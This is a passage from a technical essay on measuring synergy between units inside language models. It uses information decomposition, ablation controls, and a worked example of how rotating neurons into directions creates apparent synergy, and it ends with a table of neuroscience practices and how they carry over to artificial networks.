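Patching a head with a real output is probably safer than setting it to zero, which could give later layers an input unlike any they normally receive. Neither method fully meets the assumption behind J = R − S, because later layers may compensate for a missing head or process the replacement incorrectly. Controls from the same layers should have similar problems, so the difference between J and its value for the controls is more trustworthy than J itself.

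Like the synergy measures that neuroscientists used before 2010, the test detects only the net difference. The first and last cases in the table produce the same amount of damage, so the researcher would have to measure the damage to each part of the answer to distinguish them. In the first case, removing each head destroys a different part, whereas in the last, removing either head destroys the XOR part but leaves the shared part intact.

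The procedure also cannot directly test the synergy reported for the synergistic core, because that synergy is information about two heads' own future output lengths. Researchers would first have to calculate the heads' information about the model's answer.

### Synergy depends on the choice of units

Each spike comes from one cell, so neuroscientists have a natural source variable, though they still have to decide how to sort and bin the spikes. In a language model, a source could be a neuron, an attention head, or a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons. It could also be a feature learned by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few active features. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* used heads and experts because they are functionally similar to brain regions. That analogy is a weak reason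 for choosing them, because the choice of sources can create or remove synergy.

Suppose two neurons, X₁ and X₂, are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the target is a copy of X₁. All the information is unique to the first neuron. Now describe the same activity using two directions at 45 degrees to the neurons:

Y₁ = (X₁ + X₂) / √2

Y₂ = (X₁ − X₂) / √2

Y₁ reveals the target when the neurons match and is zero when they differ, while Y₂ does the opposite. Each direction therefore carries half a bit on its own, and together they carry the full bit.

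| Information about the target, in bits | Neurons X₁ and X₂ | Directions Y₁ and Y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First source alone | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second source alone | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both sources | 1 | 1 |
| Unique information | 1 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 0 | 0.5 |
| Synergy | 0 | 0.5 |

I_min, MMI and BROJA all give these values, so trying another of these main measures would not reveal the problem. Nothing about the network has changed, and a later layer could undo the rotation by adjusting its weights. Pakman and colleagues prove that BROJA's atoms stay the same under any invertible change to one variable at a time, such as rescaling a single neuron, so only mixing the variables changes the decomposition.

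Neurons are the preferable axes within an MLP because its activation function acts on each one separately, so rotating the activity before that step would change what the network computes. The vectors that pass between layers have no such natural axes. Rotation doesn't change the length of an attention head's output, but that length doesn't show what the head contributes.

Work from late 2026 has strengthened the case for analysing individual neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. The new estimate comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata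 warns that it depends on how strictly a single job is defined and how many weak activations are included.

In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert-neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model, and its loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. In *Part 2*, they found that single neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

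The evidence on how few neurons a model needs is less favourable. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. The share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. A decomposition of two neurons therefore covers only a tiny part of what the model uses, however readable those neurons are.

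Neurons that are easy to interpret individually can still have synergy. For example, each input to an XOR gate has a clear meaning, but neither reveals the output by itself. The new evidence suggests that analyses using rotated directions risk creating synergy between units that would be easy to interpret separately. Neurons are therefore a sensible default for MLPs, though there are exceptions. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that principal components, the directions along which activity varies most, explain the older image classifier AlexNet better than neurons do.

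Groups of neurons may also be useful units. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) shows that features learned from neurons that are active together steer language models better than features from sparse autoencoders. But treating a group as one unit hides any synergy between the neurons inside it. Researchers can avoid choosing internal units by using parts of the input as sources. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* describes work on image generators in which synergy between parts of a prompt tracks how well the model combines them in one picture. This measurement doesn't show where in the network the model combines them.

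The best check on a claim about internal mechanisms is to repeat the analysis with a second plausible set of units. If synergy appears among neurons but disappears among learned features, it depends on the choice of units, and the researcher should not present it as a property of the network alone.

### Practices for artificial networks

| Practice in neuroscience | Verdict | Reason and any change needed |
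|---|---|---|
| Correct for limited sampling | Carries over | Extra bins and dimensions can outgrow even a very large supply of samples |
| Check a second redundancy measure that could disagree | Carries over | The PID equations leave one atom undetermined in any system |
| Compare with a matched null model | Carries over | Persistence and correlation can produce apparent synergy in artificial networks too |
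| Replicate in new animals | Needs changing | Train new networks from different starting weights |
| Bin the recorded signal | Needs changing | Build rounding or noise into the network where possible, and report results at several levels |
| Count each time step as a sample | Needs changing | Take one token per text, or resample whole texts |
| Treat each recorded cell as a source | Needs changing | Justify the choice of units and repeat the analysis with another set |
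| Silence cells to test their function | Needs changing | Remove pairs separately and together, and compare them with matched controls |
| Infer links from transfer entropy | Should be dropped | The weights specify the connections, and circuit tracing estimates which ones matter |
| Allow for unrecorded neurons | Should be dropped | Researchers can read every activation |
| Base claims about function on recordings alone | Should be dropped | Researchers can test such claims directly by ablation or activation patching |
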